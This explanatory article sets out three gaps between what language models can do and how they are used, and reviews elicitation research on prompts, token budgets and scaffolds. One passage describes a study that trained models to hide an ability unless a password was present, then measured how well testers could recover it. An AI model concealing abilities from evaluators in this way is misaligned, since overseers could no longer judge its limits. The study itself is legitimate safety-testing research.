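# Product, adoption and elicitation overhangs: three gaps between what AI can do and how it is used

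## Three gaps between what AI models can do and what people use them for

"Capability overhang" is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and what people get out of it. Engineers, executives and safety researchers use the phrase mostly about large language models, the systems inside chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they apply it to at least three situations. In the first, nobody has yet discovered that a model can do a certain task. In the second, specialists know it can, but no company offers a product that lets ordinary people use it for that task. In the third, the product exists, perhaps even for free, but people ignore it or use it only for trivial things. The distinction matters because researchers close the first gap, product builders the second, and users and their employers the third.

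### Models, scaffolds and products

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what text should follow a given text. Developers first set the weights in an enormous training run, and any training they do afterwards is called post-training. A common kind is reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights stay fixed after post-training, and by "the same model" people usually mean one whose weights haven't changed.

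The same model can do better or worse depending partly on inference compute, the computing it uses while working on a task. People usually measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With more tokens, a model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts from which a checker picks the best, so it may succeed at a task it would fail with fewer tokens.

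A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, because by itself a model only produces text. A scaffold (or harness) is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop of steps. It reads the model's output, runs any command in it, returns the result and asks for the next step. With a scaffold that opens files and runs tests, a model can repair a program instead of only suggesting a repair. A product is something a person can use without assembling any of this. It contains a scaffold, sometimes a very simple one, along with an interface, accounts, permissions and a price.

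A capability is a kind of task that a given model can complete with some feasible prompt, tools and computing budget. This definition covers the best attempt anyone could get out of the model and leaves aside reliability, which is how consistently the model succeeds across repeated tries. Elicitation is the work of getting a fixed model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, lists careful prompts and outside tools among the many ways to raise a model's performance after training. More computing time and light further training can also raise it. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a study of how well such techniques find abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, people have in numerous cases drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after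 release. Passing a test therefore proves that a model has a capability, but a model that fails may still have it.

### The stages between a model and its effects

The best-known account of how trained AI models come to change the economy is "AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argues that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions set the pace.

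Narayanan described the stages in a conversation that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote up. The first is invention, meaning improvements in what models can do. The second is product development, in which companies turn those capabilities into something people can use. This is awkward because users expect software to do the same thing every time, and language models don't. In the third stage, early adopters work out what the product is good for, where it fails and how to work around the failures. The last and slowest stage is adaptation, in which whole industries reorganize and legislators sometimes have to change the law. Factories adapted to electricity in a similar way. The first electrified factories gained little, and the large gains came only when owners used electric power to run many small machines, each placed where the work needed it.

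A set of slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, follows one example through all four stages. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and the last stage, adaptation, is extreme customization of software to each user. Each stage is measured differently. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, measure models, and uplift studies measure how much better people work with a product than without it. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in June 2026, gives a simpler version with three steps: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

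Two of the three gaps are easy to place among these stages. A product overhang consists of demonstrated capabilities that no available product lets ordinary users employ, and it falls between the first and second stages. An adoption overhang consists of capabilities that available products offer but that people or organizations leave unused or use only shallowly, and it covers the last two stages. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they separate the last two stages because users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas nobody can say when an institution will reform itself. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are plain to everyone.

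An elicitation overhang consists of capabilities a model already has that nobody has yet brought out, and the four-stage map doesn't show it. The slides put methods and capabilities in a single box at the start, with benchmarks as the measure. But a benchmark score reflects what a model did with the prompt, tools and token budget that a tester happened to supply. If someone finds a much better prompt a year later, the score goes up even though the weights haven't changed, and on the map this looks the same as the invention of a new model.

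The omission matters little to Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and an ability nobody has found doesn't earn anyone money. Their framework is less useful to a developer asking what a determined user could get out of a model it has already released, because people may discover an ability after the model is deployed.

### How "overhang" came to mean several things

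The word "overhang" came to language models from an older debate about computers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. Owners could then turn that hardware over to AI, and the world would go from no powerful AI systems to a great many, with very little in between. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo compute overhang* traces "hardware overhang" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

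LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses a related term for a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, on a production planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. The term later took on more meanings. The title of *Taboo compute overhang* proposes dropping the phrase, while one reply to the post offers as a standard definition that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

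All of these uses refer to unused computing power. The earliest dated use of "capability overhang" that is easy to find, and that refers to unused abilities inside a model, is in Jack Clark (2022), *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter dated 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. (Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may already have been in use.) He was discussing a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 abilities that language models had shown at large scale but not at small scale, including arithmetic, Swahili proverbs and college medicine. Clark argued that people knew of these abilities because somebody had built a dataset for each and tested the models on it. Since nobody had built datasets for everything, he concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think". In March 2023, in a remark preserved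 in Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, Clark said that when GPT-4 was released, neither OpenAI nor the companies deploying it knew the full extent of its abilities or, therefore, of its plausible misuses. These remarks describe an elicitation overhang because they concern undiscovered abilities, not slow adoption by customers.

The meaning of "capability overhang" had begun to shift by August 2023. NEXT Conference's *Capability overhang, or the future of AI* (2023) uses the phrase to describe how people first use a new tool for the same old work and only later ask what it makes newly possible. They have yet to discover a use for the tool, and finding one need not involve learning anything new about the tool itself.

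Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, took the phrase further in the same direction. Every's *Microsoft's AI Vision* is the transcript of an interview at Microsoft's developer conference in 2025, in which Scott says that the models' reasoning has got somewhat ahead of what products do with it. Agents (models that act on a user's behalf) still lacked a memory that carries over from one task to the next, connections to outside tools and data, and a way to ask for permissions. That is a product overhang, and it was still one when Scott told start-up founders that they were sitting on a "gigantic capability overhang" and should get on with the "ugly-looking plumbing", as quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft CTO to AI startups*. By June 2026 the emphasis had moved. Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports a talk in which Scott applied the phrase to deployment,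 and said that breakthroughs were arriving faster than institutions and workflows could absorb them. That is mostly an adoption overhang. (Microsoft's write-up has Scott coining the phrase, some three and a half years after Clark printed it.)

OpenAI also used "capability overhang" in two different senses within a week. On 18 January 2026, *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. On 21 January, George Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, described it as the gap "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". Both pieces cite OpenAI's own data on how much more its heaviest users ask of the models, but they describe different quantities. If everyone made equally poor use of AI, there would be no gap in Osborne's sense,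 but the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it would still be large.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers the term "model overhang". The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes this as abilities that people will unlock later through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning (light further training) or finding the right use. The first two are elicitation, and the last might be any of the three gaps.

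The narrower terms are easier to define. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny, who built Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, defines "product overhang" as the case where a model can do something but nobody has built the product that lets it. Cherny gave that interview in 2026 but was describing a feeling the team had when he joined it in late 2024. People who worry about safety use the term "elicitation overhang", for instance in the comments under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post from after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The post argues that companies race on to the next model before anyone has finished exploring the current one, and several commenters dispute how much remains to be found. They are debating roughly what Clark meant in 2022, but "elicitation overhang" is unlikely to be confused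 with companies being slow to buy software.

### The gaps as differences between sets of tasks

The three gaps become exact once each is a difference between two sets. Fix a model and a list of tasks. Let L be the latent set, all the tasks on the list that the model can do under some feasible prompt, tools and budget. D is the set of tasks that somebody has demonstrated with this model, P the set that some available product offers, and U the set that people use it for. Each set lies inside the one before:

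U ⊆ P ⊆ D ⊆ L

The elicitation overhang is everything in L but not in D, the product overhang is everything in D but not in P, and the adoption overhang is everything in P but not in U.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model can do 80 of 100 tasks. People know it can do 70, products exist for 50, and people use it for 15.

| Where the task stands | Tasks | What would bring it into use, with the model held fixed |
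|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 20 | Nothing; it takes a different model |
| Latent, but nobody has shown it (elicitation overhang) | 10 | A discovery, then a product and users |
| Demonstrated, but in no product (product overhang) | 20 | A product, then users |
| In a product, but unused (adoption overhang) | 35 | A change in what people or organizations do |
| In use | 15 | Already in use |

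Someone who says this model has a capability overhang might mean 10 tasks, 20, 35, or all 65. The model is unable to do only 20 of the 85 unused tasks, so a sceptic who treats all 85 as evidence that it is weak would be wrong about the other 65.

The gaps come in sequence, so closing one often just enlarges the next. Suppose researchers elicit all ten latent tasks. The elicitation overhang disappears, but the product overhang grows from 20 to 30, and people still use the model for 15 tasks. If companies then build products for all 80, the adoption overhang grows to 65 and use stays at 15. Better models can also widen a gap. A new model that can do 90 of the tasks instead of 80 adds ten to the elicitation overhang when it appears, and those ten stay there until somebody tries them.

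A chatbot accepts any typed request, so in a loose sense it "offers" tasks that nobody has shown it can do. To keep P inside D, a task should count as offered only after someone has shown that the model can do it. A customer who discovers a new ability at work then demonstrates it, finds it in a product and uses it all at once, so the task moves directly from L to U.

The sets also differ in how easy they are to observe. There are records of use, lists of products and published test results, but nobody can inspect L. We know that it contains 80 tasks here only because the example is invented. With a real model, people disagree about which tasks are latent, like the 10 in the example, and which are impossible, like the other 20. One commenter under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubted that much was left to find, and asked for an example of something useful that current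 models could do but nobody was getting them to do. The reply was that people now know how to do far more with models than they did three years ago, and that being unable to name the next discovery is poor evidence that there won't be one. The commenter responded that they had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code, and attributed this to something like a lack of raw intelligence, which a scaffold can only partly make up for. Both points are fair, but neither establishes how large L is.

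U has a different weakness, which is that it shows whether a task is in use but not how widely. A task that one firm in a thousand gives to a model counts the same as one that every firm does. For many purposes it is better to draw a separate U for each person or company. L stays the same for all of them, but U may be nearly as large as P for an enthusiast and nearly empty for a colleague. Osborne's gap between keen users and everybody else compares two such U's and doesn't involve L.

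### Finding which gap a task is in

When people could in principle give a real task to a model but don't, you can usually tell which of the three gaps is responsible by asking what smallest change, without altering the model, would get them to use it for that task.

Matching a building firm's invoices against photographs of its delivery notes could fall into any of the three gaps. If every attempt fails until somebody finds that the same model can do it with a tool for enlarging parts of an image, the task was in the elicitation overhang until then. If engineers can already do it with their own script but the firm's bookkeeper can't buy anything that does it, the task is in the product overhang. If the bookkeeper's accounting program has had the feature for months but the office still checks printouts by hand, the task is in the adoption overhang.

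The model is held fixed because a better one could make up for almost any gap. It might need no special tool, work despite a clumsy product, or be so obviously good that an office abandons its old methods. If the model can vary, every unused task looks like a shortage of capability. Specifying the "smallest" change keeps people from recommending that a company reorganize when a new menu item would be enough. When a task needs several changes in a row, as an undiscovered one always does, it belongs to the gap where the first of them is missing.

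A product change can sometimes close an adoption overhang. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first release. GPT-5 then arrived with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, and use rose dramatically. By the definitions, this was an adoption overhang, because the thinking models were already available in the menu. It's therefore worth recording both which set a task has reached and who is best placed to move it further.

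It is also not always clear whether a model has been held fixed, because elicitation allows light further training and there is no agreed limit on what counts as "light". One commenter under the same LessWrong post says that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on the first training run. It would be odd to describe training on that scale as bringing out abilities the model already had. Another commenter describes a separate "post-training overhang", which they say reasoning models revealed. It is probably best to treat a small round of training as elicitation and a large one as making a new model, while accepting that cases in between are unclear.

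Three other causes, which belong to none of the gaps, also keep people from using AI for some tasks. The most obvious is missing capability, as with the 20 tasks in the example that only a different model could do.

Another is deliberate withholding. A developer may have a working system and decide not to release it, or may block certain uses of one it sells. In February 2023, in another remark that Willison collected, Clark complained about companies that build remarkable systems and then judge them too risky to release: "The future is here – and it's locked up in a datacenter". A simple count would include a withheld task in the product overhang, because someone has demonstrated it and no product offers it. But the product is missing because the developer chose to withhold it, not because nobody thought of it. If the developer is holding back 5 of the 20 tasks without a product, the product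 overhang proper is 15, and the decision to hold back the other 5 may well be right.

Price is the hardest factor to separate out, because it can look like any of the three gaps. For example, one participant in the LessWrong discussion guesses that spending as much on inference compute as on human wages, or far more, might get results from a current model that ordinary use would get from a model 6 to 12 months later, though the cost would make this rather impractical. Another doesn't count such spending as elicitation at all, because it is so inefficient. Whether it counts depends on what "feasible" means in the definition of a capability. A government laboratory may find feasible what a small firm does not, so L depends a little on who is paying. If the spending is feasible but the result isn't worth the cost, the obstacle is price, and cheaper computing may bring the task into use even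 though nobody has discovered, built or learned anything.

In practice, these causes occur together. In the Platformer interview, Cherny compares AI with the tractor, which he says appeared in the 1890s but didn't outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Farmers needed training to drive one, which is an adoption problem. Horses were also often cheaper than early tractors. And a tractor that could handle wheat might be no good for corn, so for a corn farmer the capability was missing.

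## Capabilities that stay unknown until someone finds the right prompt or tools

Researchers can test for unnoticed abilities by keeping a model fixed, changing how they use it, and measuring how much its score changes. In 2022, adding one sentence to the prompt raised a model's score from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic problems. The model could already have solved most of those problems, but earlier testers had missed this. Later experiments have found anything from large gains to none, and in some of them it is unclear whether the extra ability came from the model at all.

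### Four ways to get more out of the same model

AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time* distinguishes a model's capability from its behavior, and all of this work depends on that distinction. There are four main ways to change the behavior and see more of the capability.

A model predicts what text should come next based on its prompt, so it may answer a hastily typed question differently from a carefully written exam question. Besides instructions, a prompt can contain worked examples or a description of the form the answer should take.

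A scaffold gives the model new information during a task by adding each result, such as an error message from a program the model has just run, to the text the model reads next. This makes it a bit like a prompt that improves as the task goes on.

More inference compute lets a model work longer and make more attempts, but the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct one.

Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights slightly by training it further on a small number of examples of the desired behavior. The examples are too few to teach the model much, but they are often enough to get it to use what it learned earlier.

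These methods overlap, and people often think of only one. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that some people take "elicitation" to mean only inference compute, which he considers a small part of it. His list also includes activation steering (altering the numbers inside a model while it runs) and methods that nobody has invented yet.

### "Let's think step by step"

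The best-known case of elicitation is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Early in 2022, a team led by Jason Wei did this by putting worked examples in the prompt. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were often unnecessary. They added the words "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for a final answer.

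"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 much better at arithmetic word problems. Its share of correct answers rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. The added sentence contains no arithmetic and nothing about the particular problem, so the skill must already have been in the model's weights.

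The usual explanation is that a model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token it writes. If it has to answer a five-step problem immediately, it must do all five steps at once, whereas writing the steps down gives it more computing and lets it read its own intermediate results. The wording added to the prompt matters, though. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" did slightly worse than adding nothing.

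A 61-point gain on one test and a 30-point gain on another are hard to compare, either with each other or with the gains from building a bigger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated improvements of this sort into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If S₀(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and S₁(C) is the score of that model with the technique, the gain is the number k for which

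S₀(kC) = S₁(C)

If each tenfold increase in training compute added 20 points on a benchmark, a better prompt that added 14 points would equal about a fivefold increase in training compute, since 10^(14/20) is about 5. A prompt that added 26 points would equal about a twentyfold increase.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for prompting, scaffolds, tools, ways of choosing among several solutions, and ways of generating training data. They estimated that most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The team ran no experiments of its own, and each estimate applies only to the benchmark it was based on. For example, reasoning in steps helps a great deal with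 arithmetic but probably very little with recalling a fact such as the capital of France.

Developers later trained models to write out their steps without a special prompt. These reasoning models, which reached the public in late 2024, go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They can also make good use of much longer chains of reasoning than earlier models could.

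It is hard to say how much of this ability was already in the weights. In an interview that Scher quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company used the same base model from GPT-4o in spring 2024 until December 2025. Scher thinks the last model in that series was GPT-5.2. If Brockman is right, more than a year and a half of progress at OpenAI came from what the company did after the first large training run. GPT-4o had an enormous overhang if all of that work counts as elicitation. Under the narrower definition, which includes only light training, OpenAI was building new models from the same base.

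### What a larger token budget adds

The AI Security Institute has measured what models can do when given extra inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tests still give a model a modest number of tokens and one chance to answer, and compares this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

Their main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Adding results the institute had already collected on two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Every model in the main experiment had the same simple scaffold. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999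 answers. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved.

The table gives the average gain across models from exceeding the budget that published tests usually allow. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the usual budget and the larger one, because some budgets grew several hundredfold and others less than doubled.

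| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Average gain, in points | Rough gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
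| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains are rough averages over models that responded very differently, with a spread of 10 or 11 points, nearly as large as the gains themselves. FrontierMath also contributed only twelve problems.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the token budget above the usual level improves scores on the software benchmarks only a little. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the small gain on TerminalBench may mostly reflect how little the budget grew. The TerminalBench rate in the last column is very uncertain because it comes from such a small increase, but it fits their separate finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit. All ten models were also still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a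 model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The study gives credit if any one of a model's submissions is correct, even when the model never learned which one it was. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it overstates what a user would get. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points for models that were told whether their answers were right, and by 8.3 points for models that weren't. Programmers can often get this feedback by running tests, but someone with a new question about history usually can't.

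How tokens are used can matter as much as how many are used. Longer runs barely improve scores on HealthBench. But when the researchers divided the same total number of tokens among ten independent runs and counted a success in any of them, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as a score above the median. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rate rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose by less than 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long run. A tester who had tried only longer runs on HealthBench would have concluded that the models were already near their limit.

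Newer models also gained more from the large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget will therefore tend to underestimate new models more than old ones.

### What a different scaffold adds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models on the same questions with different scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants with questions that can require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels and gave each model three attempts at every question with each scaffold.

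ReAct, the standard scaffold, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles in turn, which are breaking the task up, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress. The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan before it uses any tools.

The largest gap within one model was 28 percentage points. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a technical fault at Anthropic spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 at the same level was only 6 points.

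Even the corrected figure may be weaker evidence about scaffolds than it seems. Starace ran all five models with reasoning switched off to keep costs down. A scaffold that makes a model plan does some of what reasoning would otherwise have done, so the gap might well be smaller with reasoning on. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two organize the work quite differently, yet in Starace's statistical analysis they helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so perhaps much of the gain came from the tools they shared.

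Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for Anthropic's three models on the easier level, once the spoiled runs were excluded. On the harder level, however, Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds. A scaffold can also hurt performance. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, answered fewer than a quarter of the easier questions correctly when its scaffold made it plan everything in advance, about 23 points below its best result.

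The same thing happened by accident on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team that runs the benchmark reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that the same model did far better inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team confirmed a score of 78% and, about a week after its first report, published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

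An older model, Opus 4.1, did almost 10 points better with the team's scaffold than with Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why the order had reversed. One guess was that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, and another was that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models were limiting a stronger one. If either is right, the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for its successor, and a tester who keeps using it will underestimate the new model.

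Opus 4.5's score then rose from 78% to 95% without any elicitation, because the team corrected the grading. A low score can therefore also mean that the test is faulty. The automatic grader had marked valid answers wrong in eight tasks, and another task had become impossible. Most of these faults had gone unnoticed while the best systems scored around 20%.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

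In most elicitation research, nobody knows how well the model could do. If a new prompt raises a score by ten points, there may be another ten that no one has found. *The Elicitation Game* avoided this problem by training models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Testing each model with the password showed how well it could do, so the paper could measure how much of that performance other methods recovered without it.

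The team gave some of the models an ordinary password lock. It locked others with a new method, based on a technique called circuit breaking, that interferes with the model's internal processing when the password is missing. The new method made the ability harder to recover.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while activation steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the models with the new kind of lock. The study found signs that combining techniques helps, and it recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

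A tester who could only prompt those models would have concluded that they couldn't program. Many outside testers are in that position, because fine-tuning requires either the weights or the developer's permission. Failed prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is much stronger if fine-tuning fails too.

The experiment's implications for abilities that nobody hid are less clear. The researchers knew which ability they were looking for and could train on examples of it, but someone has to think of a task before a model can be fine-tuned on examples of it. Each model also had a complete skill behind a sort of switch, whereas an undiscovered natural ability might consist of several pieces that no one has yet put together. Finding it could take a new tool or a new way of dividing up the work.

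### When the scaffold has the ability

The prompt "Let's think step by step" can't have taught GPT-3 arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. But a scaffold may contain thousands of lines of code, and at some point the code, rather than the model, solves the problem.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually good case for working out where that point is. Strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks were 3,900 questions, drawn from four sets, about what people in a story know, believe or want. A typical question might ask where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was out of the room. Each strong model was given 195 questions with their answers and could write any code and prompts.

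GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 on its own across the four sets, where 1 is a perfect score. With a scaffold, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs, and every run beat the starting score. The best run, which used a scaffold by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold.

Qian and colleagues argue that the scaffolds mainly recover "latent competence", which the small model has but doesn't reliably use. Their evidence is that the scaffolds helped most where the model had done worst without them, with a correlation of 0.75. But the same pattern would appear if the scaffolds answered the questions themselves. If a program gets 95% right regardless of the model, the improvement will be largest wherever the model alone did worst.

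In many runs, the strong model had more or less worked out rules for solving the puzzles and written them down. In the best run, code or fixed rules settled 86% of the questions without the small model's judgment. In a run with a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7, they settled 100% and the score was 0.879, so the small model, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed nothing to that result. Scores tended to be higher in runs where the code answered more of the questions.

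Some of the improvement probably came from latent ability. Every scaffold included a step for formatting answers or reading them correctly, which recovers answers that the model knew but gave in the wrong format. Another target model, Gemini-3.5-flash, scored 98% on one of the harder sets without help, but only 49% on a set with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. A model that does so well on a harder set can surely follow what a character believes, so the low score more likely came from how the questions were asked.

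When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, it averaged 0.681, a gain of 0.193. With scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, it averaged 0.875, a gain of 0.387. GPT-5.4-mini's own scaffolds also relied on code, but it wrote that code itself, with help only from a programming environment and 195 worked answers. It could therefore achieve about half of the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds on its own, and it is reasonable to count that half as an elicitation overhang, while the other half is better described as GPT-5.5's ability stored in a program.

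For other scaffolds, a simple check is to replace the model with a much weaker one, or with none. If the score hardly changes, most of it came from the scaffold. Another check is whether the scaffold works on tasks its builder never saw. A web browser or a calculator passes easily, since a model that knows when to use a calculator can use it for almost anything, but a page of rules for one type of puzzle doesn't. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of overhangs similarly argues that if a person has to write a detailed prompt for each task, some of the intelligence in the result is that person's.

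### How much is left to find

These experiments compare two known methods, one better than the other, so they show how much testers had missed but not how much everybody is still missing. Gabriel Alfour, who wrote *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, thinks a lot remains and people consistently underestimate it. He says there are still massive returns to spending a single hour learning to write better prompts. He grants that people have already made the easiest discoveries, but he thinks a safety tester who wants to be sure of a model's limits would have to be better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

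Scher knows of no way to disprove the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years' work by a strong team and a tenth of the computing used in their first training run. He thinks most people who worry about AI risk would say the claim is false. In his judgment, the last models that people fully explored were probably the BERT family of language models from 2018 and, before that, the image classifier ResNet-50 from 2015. Thousands of researchers spent years on those models, but a leading model now has only a few months before a better one replaces it.

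In the main reply to Alfour's post, a commenter argues that the elicitation overhang has probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning is itself a very thorough elicitation method, because the model tries a huge number of approaches and training strengthens the ones that work. Little overhang should therefore remain on the kinds of task a developer trains on, at the token budgets it uses in training. The commenter accepts that models may do worse than they could on messy real-world work, where success is hard to check, but proposes a rough upper limit on that gap. It assumes that, with perfect elicitation, a model would do as well on messy work as it already does on the tasks it trained on.

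The evidence from coding mostly supports this reply. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding tools. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model only a command line. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the figures come from different models and dates. Comparisons using the same model are better controlled. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers got 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic had reported 70% with its own scaffold. For Claude Opus 4, another commenter gives 67% with a minimal scaffold and 74% with a better one. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) removed every tool from a coding scaffold except the command line and a viewer for media files, and found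 that the model still completed tasks at about the same rate.

A gain of five to seven points is useful, but it doesn't suggest a large reserve of hidden ability. An older experiment by METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, points the same way. METR built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and estimated how much a modest extra effort at elicitation would improve their performance. A commenter on Alfour's post says that OpenAI's own post-training made far more difference than METR's efforts, and that METR would therefore have gained more by waiting six months for the next version.

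CORE-Bench complicates this, because it also consists largely of work with code, yet changing the scaffold nearly doubled the score. A scaffold built for comparing models had held Opus 4.5 back, and the model scored higher with a product that Anthropic already sold. Barbaste and Schmid show that a simple scaffold can be nearly as good as an elaborate one, but not that any scaffold will do. A tester who picks an unsuitable one can still miss half of what a model can do. This supports Alfour's claim that people underestimate models, but not the further claim that a great deal remains for future engineers to discover, since Anthropic's customers already had the better scaffold.

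Outside coding, the evidence for a remaining overhang is better. The AI Security Institute found double-digit gains in mathematics and expert knowledge just from larger budgets and repeated attempts. It describes its methods as deliberately simple, so more elaborate ones might add more. In cybersecurity, all ten models on the capture-the-flag exercises and three of the five on a long simulated attack were still improving when they ran out of tokens. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, had already described that field as being in a "capability overhang", where elicitation keeps revealing more abilities. Some of these gains were expensive, however, and the commenter who thinks the overhang has shrunk expects that it would take very heavy spending on inference to buy a head start of 6 to 12 months.

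The two sides have the least evidence about messy, open-ended work. One commenter blames poor elicitation for most of the blunders models make when running a simulated vending business or operating a computer through its screen, since the same models make far fewer when coding. Developers have put much more effort into coding, which earns them money. Another commenter replies that models may just be worse at using a screen. After a trial in which Claude ran a small shop, Anthropic blamed many of Claude's mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and convenient tools.

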